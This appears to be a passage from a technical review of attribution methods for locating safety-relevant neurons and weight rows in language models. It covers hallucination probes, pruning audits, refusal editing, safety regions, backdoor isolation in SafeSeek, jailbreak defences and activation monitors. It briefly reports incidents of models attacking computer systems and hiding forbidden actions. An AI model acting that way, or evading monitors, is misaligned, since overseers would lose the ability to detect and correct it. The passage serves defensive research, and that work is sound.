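| Question set | Neurons in the sparse probe | Of these, correlated above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set | Jaccard overlap across resampled data | Also at the top of a dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

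Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close partner that the probe left out. This figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for randomly chosen neurons, because Gemma has 348,160 MLP neurons and many of them might also have such a partner. The resampling result is clearer. An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share six or seven neurons. That is far more than expected by chance, but about a third of the list changes even though the questions come from the same pool.

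### Why a sparse probe picks one unit from a group

Training a probe minimises its prediction error plus a penalty on its weights. A lasso probe uses an L1 penalty, proportional to Σ|*w*|, and produces a sparse list of neurons. A ridge probe uses an L2 penalty, proportional to Σ*w*², and produces a dense list.

Suppose A and B always have the same activation and the best prediction needs their weights to add up to 2. The penalties for three ways of splitting that weight are:

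| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When A and B have identical activations, an even split minimizes the L2 penalty, while the L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them. Under L1, a tiny difference between the units therefore determines which one gets all the weight. If A's activations are 5% larger than B's, the same output requires a weight of 1.905 on A alone, a total of 1.951 split evenly, or 2 on B alone, so L1 puts all the weight on A. L2 still splits the weight almost evenly, giving A 0.999 and B 0.951. In another sample, B's activations might be slightly larger, and L1 would then put all the weight on B.

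The same arithmetic explains why sparse and dense probes can disagree about the top units while predicting equally well. Take probes that predict the output of example network 2, with penalties too light to affect the fit:

| Probe | A | B | C | Top unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparse (L1) | 2 or 0 | 0 or 2 | 1.5 | A or B |
| dense (L2) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | C |

Both probes predict the output perfectly, but their top units never match. The low overlap that Cavus and colleagues found, between 0 and 25%, therefore indicates correlated neurons and doesn't justify trusting the dense list more. The dense probe spreads weight thinly across large groups, much as Shapley values do, and neither probe shows that the output ignores B. An elastic-net probe combines the two penalties, so it shares weight within a correlated group but still drops neurons that predict nothing.

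### Detection without a fixed set of neurons

Probes also transfer between question sets, which is further evidence that the signal is spread across many neurons. The sparse probes for web searches and biomedical questions had no neurons in common, yet the web-search probe detected hallucinations on biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.81. Its balanced accuracy was only 54%, so it ranked the answers well but its cutoff did not transfer. A few neurons did recur, including neuron 4146 in layer 16, which appeared in the trivia and biomedical sets for Gemma and again in MedGemma. This makes it a good candidate for testing on its own.

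The evidence that the selected neurons affect behaviour is weaker. Zeroing nine of them lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. The significance test compares zeroing the selected neurons to leaving the model intact, not to zeroing random neurons. In MedGemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while zeroing random neurons raised it by 1.8.

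The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret, since suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should make answers more accurate. One possible explanation is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, which can include some whose activity predicts a correct answer, whereas Gao and colleagues altered only neurons whose activity predicts a hallucination. Another is that Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as wrong, so a more cautious model would lose accuracy. They also did not check whether suppression harmed the model's general abilities.

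### Stability and damage in Llama-3.1-8B

In a July 2026 paper comparing rankings of weight-matrix rows, Eswar and colleagues tested directly whether a stable ranking is correct. They set many rows to zero at once, which fixes each row's output at zero, and did not retrain the model.

They removed rows in two orders. Removing the lowest-ranked rows first should do little damage if the ranking is good, and removing the highest-ranked first should do a lot. They measured damage by perplexity:

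perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The intact model scores 10.6. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so blind guessing would score about 128,000.

One of the rankings comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides each unit's relevance *R*, its share of the output's score, among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

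*Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *Rⱼ* × *xᵢwᵢⱼ* / Σ*ₖ* *xₖwₖⱼ*

In example network 1, the capped term has relevance 1. A contributed 1 and B contributed 2 to the sum inside the bracket, so A gets 1/3 and B gets 2/3. C gets 0.4. These scores match the IG scores, but the agreement does not show that B should get twice as much credit as A.

To measure stability, Eswar and colleagues calculated scores from 8 text samples and again from 128 samples that included those 8. They then removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked lowest:

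| Ranking | Spearman correlation, 8 against 128 samples | Perplexity after removal | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size × input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 28.5% |
| mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 29.9% |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 | 38.3% |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.945 | 66 | 39.2% |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 29.2% |
| random | – | 762,286 | 31.6% |
| intact model | – | 10.6 | 67.1% |

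The mean-activation ranking is almost perfectly repeatable because the size of a row's activation changes little from one text to another. But activation size does not show how much later layers depend on a row, and removing the lowest-ranked rows leaves the model worse than blind guessing. Ranking rows by the size of their weights uses no data, so new data cannot change the ranking, but removing its lowest 30% raised perplexity to about a million.

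IG was more stable than LRP, and removing rows by its ranking also did less damage to the model, so instability is not evidence of a better ranking. Removing 30% of rows without retraining hurts the model under every method, so the better rankings are only better by comparison. With LRP, accuracy on the eight tasks was no higher than with random removal.

The mean-activation ranking placed some important rows at the top, although it left others at the bottom. Removing its top 5% of rows raised perplexity to 715,000, compared with 653,000 for IG's top 5% and at most about 5,600 for a random 5%. In Gemma-3-12B, the ranking was also correct for the lowest 10% of rows. Removing them left perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while removing IG's lowest 10% raised it to 57.1. But removing the lowest 30% raised perplexity to 188 million with the mean-activation ranking and only 135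 with IG. A ranking can therefore be reliable for one model or one part of the list and unreliable elsewhere.

### Choosing layers or choosing rows

Much of the advantage of LRP and IG on this test comes from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues copied the number of rows that each method removed from each layer, but picked the rows within those layers at random:

| Model and method | Rows chosen by the method | Random rows in the same layers |
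|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IG | 98 | 1,301 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LRP | 830 | 459 |
| Qwen3-8B, IG | 229 | 3,239 |
| Qwen3-8B, LRP | 724 | 649 |

The entries are perplexities. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing random rows from anywhere in the model gave a perplexity of 762,286, so most of the improvement comes from knowing how many rows can be removed from each layer. IG also chooses rows well within layers. LRP does slightly or considerably worse than chance within layers, but a comparison with random rows from the whole model would have missed this, because LRP's overall score is far better than that baseline.

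### When methods agree in the audit

Mean activation and Wanda agreed most about which rows were dispensable, but both were wrong. For the lowest-ranked 30% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B, their Jaccard overlap was 0.91 in attention layers and 0.70 in MLPs. LRP and IG had an overlap of about 0.5 in each, where chance is 0.18. Wanda and mean activation make similar mistakes because both depend heavily on activation size. Fan and colleagues warned about similar methods reinforcing each other in this way. Someone who counted votes among these four methods could easily have chosen the wrong pair.

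Agreement is more informative between methods that work differently. Removing the rows that both LRP and IG placed in their bottom 30% did almost no harm, giving a perplexity of 10.7. Comparing this with the removal of either method's full bottom 30% is unfair, because an overlap of 0.5 implies that the shared rows make up only about 20% of the model. Still, removing the lowest 20% by IG alone gave a perplexity of 39. Removing just the 5% of rows with the lowest combined rank gave 12.6, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the shared rows, since nearly all of that 5% should be among them. If the shared-row result holds up, requiring two dissimilar methods to agree is a sensible precaution for pruning, where the main danger is deleting something important.

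### Two sets of rows that install refusal

For editing, Eswar and colleagues found that two methods can disagree almost completely and both succeed. They used 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. On each prompt they measured a margin, the average logit of words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average logit of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". LRP or IG then scored how far each row pushed the margin towards compliance. The final score was

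score = push on harmful prompts − push on harmless prompts − λ × importance for ordinary text

with each quantity converted to a percentile rank within its layer. The last term protects rows that the model needs for writing in general. They set the top-scoring rows to zero and chose λ and the number of rows from up to 36 combinations, reporting the one with the most refusals among those that met limits on side effects. Choosing the best of many settings probably makes the reported rates somewhat optimistic.

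Against requests for hateful content, LRP raised refusal from 49% to 82% by removing 2% of rows, and IG raised it to 84% by removing 0.5%. Yet the overlap between their top 1% of rows was only the 3 to 6% mentioned earlier. To check that the particular rows mattered, the researchers compared LRP's edit with random rows from the same layers in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Type of harmful request | Rows removed | Refusal, LRP rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers |
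|---|---|---|---|
| hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

Unlike in the perplexity test, LRP's choice of rows within each layer clearly matters here, but comparing it with the random control exaggerates the gain. On hateful requests, LRP's edit raised refusal about 33 points above the intact model's 49%. The gap to the control was 54 points because removing random rows lowered refusal well below 49%. The medical and legal edits removed so many rows that accuracy on school mathematics fell from 51% to zero, and a random edit of that size may leave the model too damaged to write a refusal. The researchers ran this control only for LRP, so the evidence that IG's choice of rows matters is less direct.

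The edits had side effects even at smaller sizes. After the LRP edit for hate, the model refused only 0.4% of the matched harmless prompts, but it refused 78% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, up from about 30%. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell by 22 percentage points. Which method worked better also depended on the model. IG produced more refusals than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on two smaller Llama models, but the two were about even on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

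### What the two edits leave open

Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as occupying a "redundant subspace" because many different edits can install it. A and B in example network 1 are redundant in a different sense, since either can sustain the output alone. In the refusal case, removing either set of rows stopped the model from complying with many harmful requests, so the remaining rows did not sustain compliance.

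This result could arise if compliance works like min(*a*, *b*), so that removing either part ends it. It could also arise if thousands of rows each add a little to compliance, so that removing enough of them from anywhere causes refusal. Removing progressively larger parts of each set, separately and together, would help distinguish these two mechanisms.

On hateful requests, the two sets of top 1% rows have an overlap of 0.059, so they still share about 1,500 rows. Those rows might account for much of each set's effect. Removing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would show whether they do.

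Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not test necessity. They call a set of rows faithful if removing it produces the intended effect and removing random rows from the same layers does not. Meeting this standard is enough for someone who wants a working edit, but it does not show that refusal depends on those rows in the intact model, or that no other set could work equally well.

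### Four properties of a unit

Suppose units A and B always have the same activation, as in the example networks. A unit's score is repeatable if it stays the same on new data. The unit is predictive if its activation helps forecast the output. It is sufficient here if restoring it alone raises the output, and necessary if removing it lowers the output.

| Unit | Repeatable | Predictive | Sufficient | Necessary |
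|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in example network 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A in example network 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B in example network 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| A when the output is min(*a*, *b*) | yes | yes | no | yes |

The first two columns are the same for every unit, so resampling and probing cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires both kinds of intervention. The difference matters a lot for editing the neurons, but it may not matter for building a hallucination detector, because a probe can work well even if its list of neurons changes with each sample.

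## What safety claims attribution can support

The evidence needed from an attribution score depends on the safety claim it is meant to support. A company that wants to flag false answers only needs units that predict them, but an auditor who traces refusals to certain units is making a claim about what the model would do without those units. Redundancy among units makes some safety claims easier to support and others nearly impossible.

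### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| these units detect the behaviour | accurate predictions on new data | helpful, since any of them may do |
| changing these units controls it | a change to the units, with checks for side effects | switching one on may be enough, but switching one off may do nothing |
| the behaviour depends on these units | removal of the whole group | scores for single units are too low |
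| freezing these units protects it | further training with the units frozen, then a test | helpful if training weakens only some copies |
| no other unit does this | tests of everything outside the group | a unit that scores zero may still be a backup |

Of the safety claims, detection requires the least from attribution. In example network 2, B predicts the output as well as A does, so a monitor can read either unit, or average the two if their activations are noisy. Hallucination probes likewise detect false answers even though their lists of neurons change from sample to sample. But network 2 does not use B to compute its output, so retraining may change B while the behaviour stays the same, and someone has to retest the monitor after every update.

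When a model has several copies of a behaviour, switching it on is easier than switching it off. In example network 1, switching on either A or B brings the first term to its cap, but switching off one of them changes nothing. An investigator who wants to suppress a behaviour therefore has to find every copy. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this for backdoors, which make a model produce an attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. They planted a backdoor and trained two masks, each keeping some units and switching off the rest. One mask had to keep the backdoor working, and the other had to leave a model that behaves normally even when the trigger is present. With only the first requirement, the units they identified could include one copy of the backdoor and miss another, so the second requirement is needed to capture them all. Switching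 off the identified units, 0.42% of the total, lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of the model's general performance. A backdoor added by fine-tuning may be easier to isolate than a behaviour the model learned in its original training.

Showing that a behavior depends on a group of units requires removing the whole group. Several studies report that disabling a small part of a current model can remove most of its refusals. This shows that refusal on the tested prompts depends on that part as a whole, but not how much each unit in it matters.

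Attribution gives the least support to the claim that no other unit does the same job. A low score cannot rule a unit out, because the unit may be a dormant backup. Even if removing a unit ends the behaviour completely, that does not establish the claim. If the output is min(*a*, *b*), removing A ends the behaviour and shows that nothing else can replace A, but B is just as necessary.

### Four ways to find a safety region

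Some researchers look for a "safety region", a subset of a model's weights that governs how it responds to harmful requests. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, February 2026) proposes three requirements for such a region. Changing it should change the model's safety behaviour, changing it should leave other abilities intact, and different sets of harmful prompts should lead to the same region. Earlier work had mostly tested the first two, so Li, Su and colleagues tested the third.

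One study applied four published methods to ten datasets each. SNIP and Wanda, which come from one paper and count as one method, score single weights by their effect on the loss or on a layer's output. SafeNeuron scores rows and columns of weight matrices by removing them, and selects those that rank high on every harmful prompt in the dataset. NLSR selects weights within LoRA matrices, a small set of extra weights that developers train instead of the full model. SafeLayer looks for a run of whole layers.

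The measure of overlap was the number of units in all ten regions divided by the number in any of them. The researchers then identified a region for harmless prompts in the same way, subtracted it from each safety region, and measured the overlap again:

| Method | Overlap of ten regions | After subtracting general-purpose units |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
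| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The ranges cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs. SafeLayer's first stage gave consistent layers, but the team could not reproduce the second stage, which is supposed to set the exact boundaries.

All these figures are far above chance. If ten random regions each contain a fraction *k* of the units, then

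chance overlap ≈ *k*¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − *k*)¹⁰)

At *k* = 1% this is about 10⁻¹⁹, and at the 20% that NLSR uses it is about 10⁻⁷. The methods clearly find many of the same units again, but they do not find one fixed region, which a developer would need in order to say where *the* safety weights are.

The fall in overlap after subtraction suggests that much of the agreement came from units that matter for almost any text. Suppose each region has 100 units, of which 93 are common to all ten regions and 7 are different every time. The overlap is 93/163, or 0.57. If 78 of the common units are general-purpose, subtracting them leaves 15 common units and 7 varying ones in each region, and the overlap falls to 15/85, or 0.18. SafeNeuron's results look much like this. Subtraction may also remove units that are a real part of refusal, because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it.

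The source of the prompts also affects the measured overlap. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, nine of the ten datasets came from one collection and the tenth from the method's original paper. When Li and colleagues added the datasets one by one, the overlap after subtraction seemed to settle, with the last of the nine lowering it by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order and added the original paper's dataset last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. Sampling only from the one collection would have made the region look stable.

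### Why NeST reports more overlap

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. To make models refuse harmful requests more reliably, its method trains a linear probe in each layer to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, then keeps the MLP neurons whose probe weights are positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. Across ten models, the neuron sets from different random seeds had an average Jaccard overlap of 77%, ranging from 63% to 91%. Sets from two different collections of harmful prompts overlapped by 90% on average, and by more than that in six of the ten models.

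Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to neurons that are redundant or close to the cutoff. This is plausible given how training works. If neurons A and B always have the same activation, each training step changes their probe weights by the same amount, so without a penalty on the weights, any random difference between their initial weights remains. When the cutoff falls between the two final weights, the seed determines which neuron is listed.

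These percentages are not directly comparable with those for safety regions, because overlap falls as more sets enter the comparison. The table converts NeST's figures into ten-way overlaps under two assumptions about how the sets vary, treating both figures as comparisons of two sets at a time:

| How the sets vary | Two-way overlap of 77% becomes | Two-way overlap of 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|
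| a fixed core, with the remaining units new each time | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| each unit equally likely to drop out of a common pool | 0.25 | 0.59 |

Most of the converted figures fall within the range of 0.28 to 0.72 that Li and colleagues found in most settings, so the number of sets could explain much of the apparent conflict. But NeST's probe already contrasts harmful with harmless prompts, so it may be fairer to compare its converted figures with the overlaps after subtraction, and most of them are higher. However, the comparison between collections changed only the harmful prompts and kept the harmless ones, which makes agreement more likely. The cutoffs also differ. Both papers used versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so running NeST on Li and colleagues' ten datasets would give a direct comparison.

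High overlap would still show only that the probe is repeatable. Its neurons predict whether a prompt is harmful, and the model may or may not use them to refuse.

### Sets that are useful without being unique

Defenders of these methods can reply that a set of units can be useful without being unique. In the audit of Llama-3.1-8B, two edits that shared very few rows both increased refusal. Li and colleagues present their result as a diagnosis of consistency, not as evidence that the methods fail in practice.

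NeST, for example, groups the selected neurons by similarity, trains one shared adjustment to the incoming weights of each group, and freezes the rest of the model. The average success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, fell from 44.5% to 1.1%. Full fine-tuning reached 1.0% but trained 7.6 billion parameters on average, compared with NeST's 0.4 million. When a different model judged the answers, NeST reduced the rate from 17.0% to 3.9%. Average accuracy also fell, from 60.9% to 57.2% on a broad knowledge test and from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions.

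However, successful tuning does not show that the units were responsible for refusal beforehand. In example network 1, C carries a different signal from A and B. If a developer retrains C's incoming weights so that it switches on whenever A does, C will raise the output on exactly those inputs, despite having had no connection with A's signal before. Tuning the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much the choice of neurons matters, but NeST's comparisons do not include this control.

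Freezing is harder to justify because it is meant to protect against training that has not happened yet. Suppose a developer freezes A's weight in example network 1 and trains the rest. If B's weight falls from 2 to 0, A keeps the first term at 1, so the redundancy helps, but if B's weight falls to −1, it cancels A and the term drops to 0. Freezing both weights would prevent that, but training could still make C's weight negative.

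Evidence that freezing safety-related units preserves safety is mixed. Yu and colleagues identified a set containing 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of neurons, and froze it while training the model to be more helpful. The model kept 96.5% of its safety. To credit the choice of units, we would have to compare this result with ordinary fine-tuning and with freezing the same number of random units. Li and colleagues point out that earlier studies disagree. SafeNeuron and SafeLayer reported that freezing their regions preserved safety during fine-tuning, while work that used SNIP and Wanda to select regions found that freezing them did not stop fine-tuning attacks. Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of training, because an attacker deliberately looks for changes that get around the frozen part.

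### Redundancy as a safeguard

Redundancy complicates attribution, but it can make a safeguard less likely to fail. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) borrow the engineering idea of a fail-closed system, which denies access when one of its parts breaks. They want refusal to have several independent pathways, each able to produce a refusal on its own. In their view, current models spread refusal over several internal features, but these do not compensate for one another.

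Their training method repeatedly finds a pattern of activations that the model relies on to refuse, blocks it together with any patterns found earlier, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Across six kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate was 1.6%. In the five models they tested, the method lowered attack success by 90 to 97%, and the models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average.

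Whether pathways fail independently matters more than how many there are. If three pathways each fail on 10% of attacks, all three fail together on 0.1% of attacks when the failures are independent, but on 10% when the same attacks defeat all three. Coalson and Hong report that the jailbreaks they tried could not fully suppress all the pathways at once, though other attacks might.

If a safeguard were completely redundant, every pathway would have a removal score of zero. A high removal score for a safety unit can therefore indicate that the safeguard has a single point of failure. A low score could mean that the unit is irrelevant or that the safeguard is well protected, and only removing units jointly can distinguish the two.

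### Locations after further training

Even a correct location may not survive the next round of training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, a May 2026 paper, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic, sentiment and pronoun choice while trying to preserve performance on science questions. They searched for the task's circuit again throughout training and measured how far it had moved:

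distance = Σ | effect of a connection after training − its effect before |

with the sum rescaled so that tasks are comparable. Circuits moved on every task, and attention components changed much more than MLPs. The pronoun circuit changed substantially even though the model already had an accuracy above 85% before training. The measure can overstate movement, because it also rises when effects grow in proportion. If training doubled the weights of example network 2 from 2, 0 and 1.5 to 4, 0 and 3, the distance before rescaling would be 3.5 although the ranking had not changed.

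The more practical test was whether locations found before training can guide the choice of which parts to train. The researchers trained the whole model, only the 800 components they had located, or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. On arithmetic, training either set of 800 worked better than training the whole model, but the located components did not do substantially better than the random ones. Most of the benefit apparently came from training fewer parameters. Locations found after a trial run of full fine-tuning worked much better, which supports the explanation that the earlier locations were out of date.

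The results were slightly better for knowledge, which depends more on MLPs. The researchers trained models to forget the biology knowledge covered by a test of potentially hazardous information. Accuracy on that test then was 26.4% with located components, 28.4% with random ones and 31.5% with full training. The two-point gap between located and random components is small, but guessing among the test's four options would give 25%, so there was little room for a larger gap.

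None of these experiments measured refusal. The closest evidence comes from NeST, which reused neurons selected in ten base models to repair versions that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, finance and other purposes. The jailbreak success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. Because NeST uses MLP neurons, this result fits the finding that MLPs change less. But NeST also retrained those neurons in each new version, so the result does not show that the fine-tuned models were still using them to refuse. An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by scoring the units again after each update.

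### How laboratories use internal evidence

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. The team used to aim mainly at a full account of how models work, by breaking them into components and explaining how these interact. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team.

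Anthropic's team is developing monitors that read a model's activations directly, partly because a model's written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that use tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team also investigates incidents, including cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

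Correlated units do little harm in monitoring, which only needs the activations to detect a problem. Finding the cause of an incident is harder because a signal that was active when the model misbehaved may have had no influence, like B in example network 2. Investigators need an intervention to rule that out. Neither monitoring nor incident investigation requires proof that no other unit was involved.

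### A reporting standard for one claim

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting necessity and sufficiency as scores, since redundant pathways make it hard for any small set of units to be strictly necessary. In simplified form:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the set / performance of the intact model)

sufficiency = performance with only the set / performance of the intact model

where "without" means replacing the units with reference values. For example network 1 with all units on and a zero baseline, the scores are:

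| Set | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 0.71 |
| A and B | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If a unit scores much higher on sufficiency than on necessity, another unit is probably redundant with it. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing each result with random sets of the same size, repeating the analysis with different seeds, and checking the effect on other behaviours.

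Suppose an auditor wants to claim that a model's habit of agreeing with users' false statements depends on 20 MLP neurons. With invented figures, a report of that claim could look like this:

| Item | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|
| Method | integrated gradients of the logit gap between agreeing and disagreeing, all MLP neurons moving together, 100 steps, 500 prompts |
| Baseline | each neuron's average on neutral prompts; removal repeated with values from other prompts, with similar results |
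| Correlated partners | 22 neurons outside the list correlate above 0.7 with a member, compared with 9 for random lists; 8 more gain influence once the 20 are gone |
| Joint removal | agreement is 60% in the intact model, 40% without the 20, 55% without the 30 partners and 15% without all 50 |
| Matched controls | removing random neurons from the same layers, with similar activations, leaves agreement at 58% for sets of 20 and 56% for sets of 50 |
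| Overlap against chance | lists from two halves of the data share 12 of 20 neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.43; chance is 0.00003 among 400,000 neurons |

The auditor should choose the neurons on one set of prompts and measure the effect of removing them on another, because neurons chosen for their effect on certain prompts will look more important on those prompts. Correlation alone would have missed the eight neurons that respond only after the others are removed, so the search for partners needs a second round of scoring. It also helps to check that the model still agrees with true statements, since agreement could also fall because the model disagrees indiscriminately or has become incoherent.

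The necessity score is 0.33 for the original 20 neurons and 0.75 for all 50. Removing the partners lowers agreement by only 5 points while the original neurons are present, but by 25 points once those are gone, so the two groups are partly redundant. The auditor could write that, on these prompts and in this version of the model, most of the agreement with false statements depends on the 50 neurons together. The same claim about the original 20 would hold for only a third of the agreement, and the figures do not show that no other neurons are involved.
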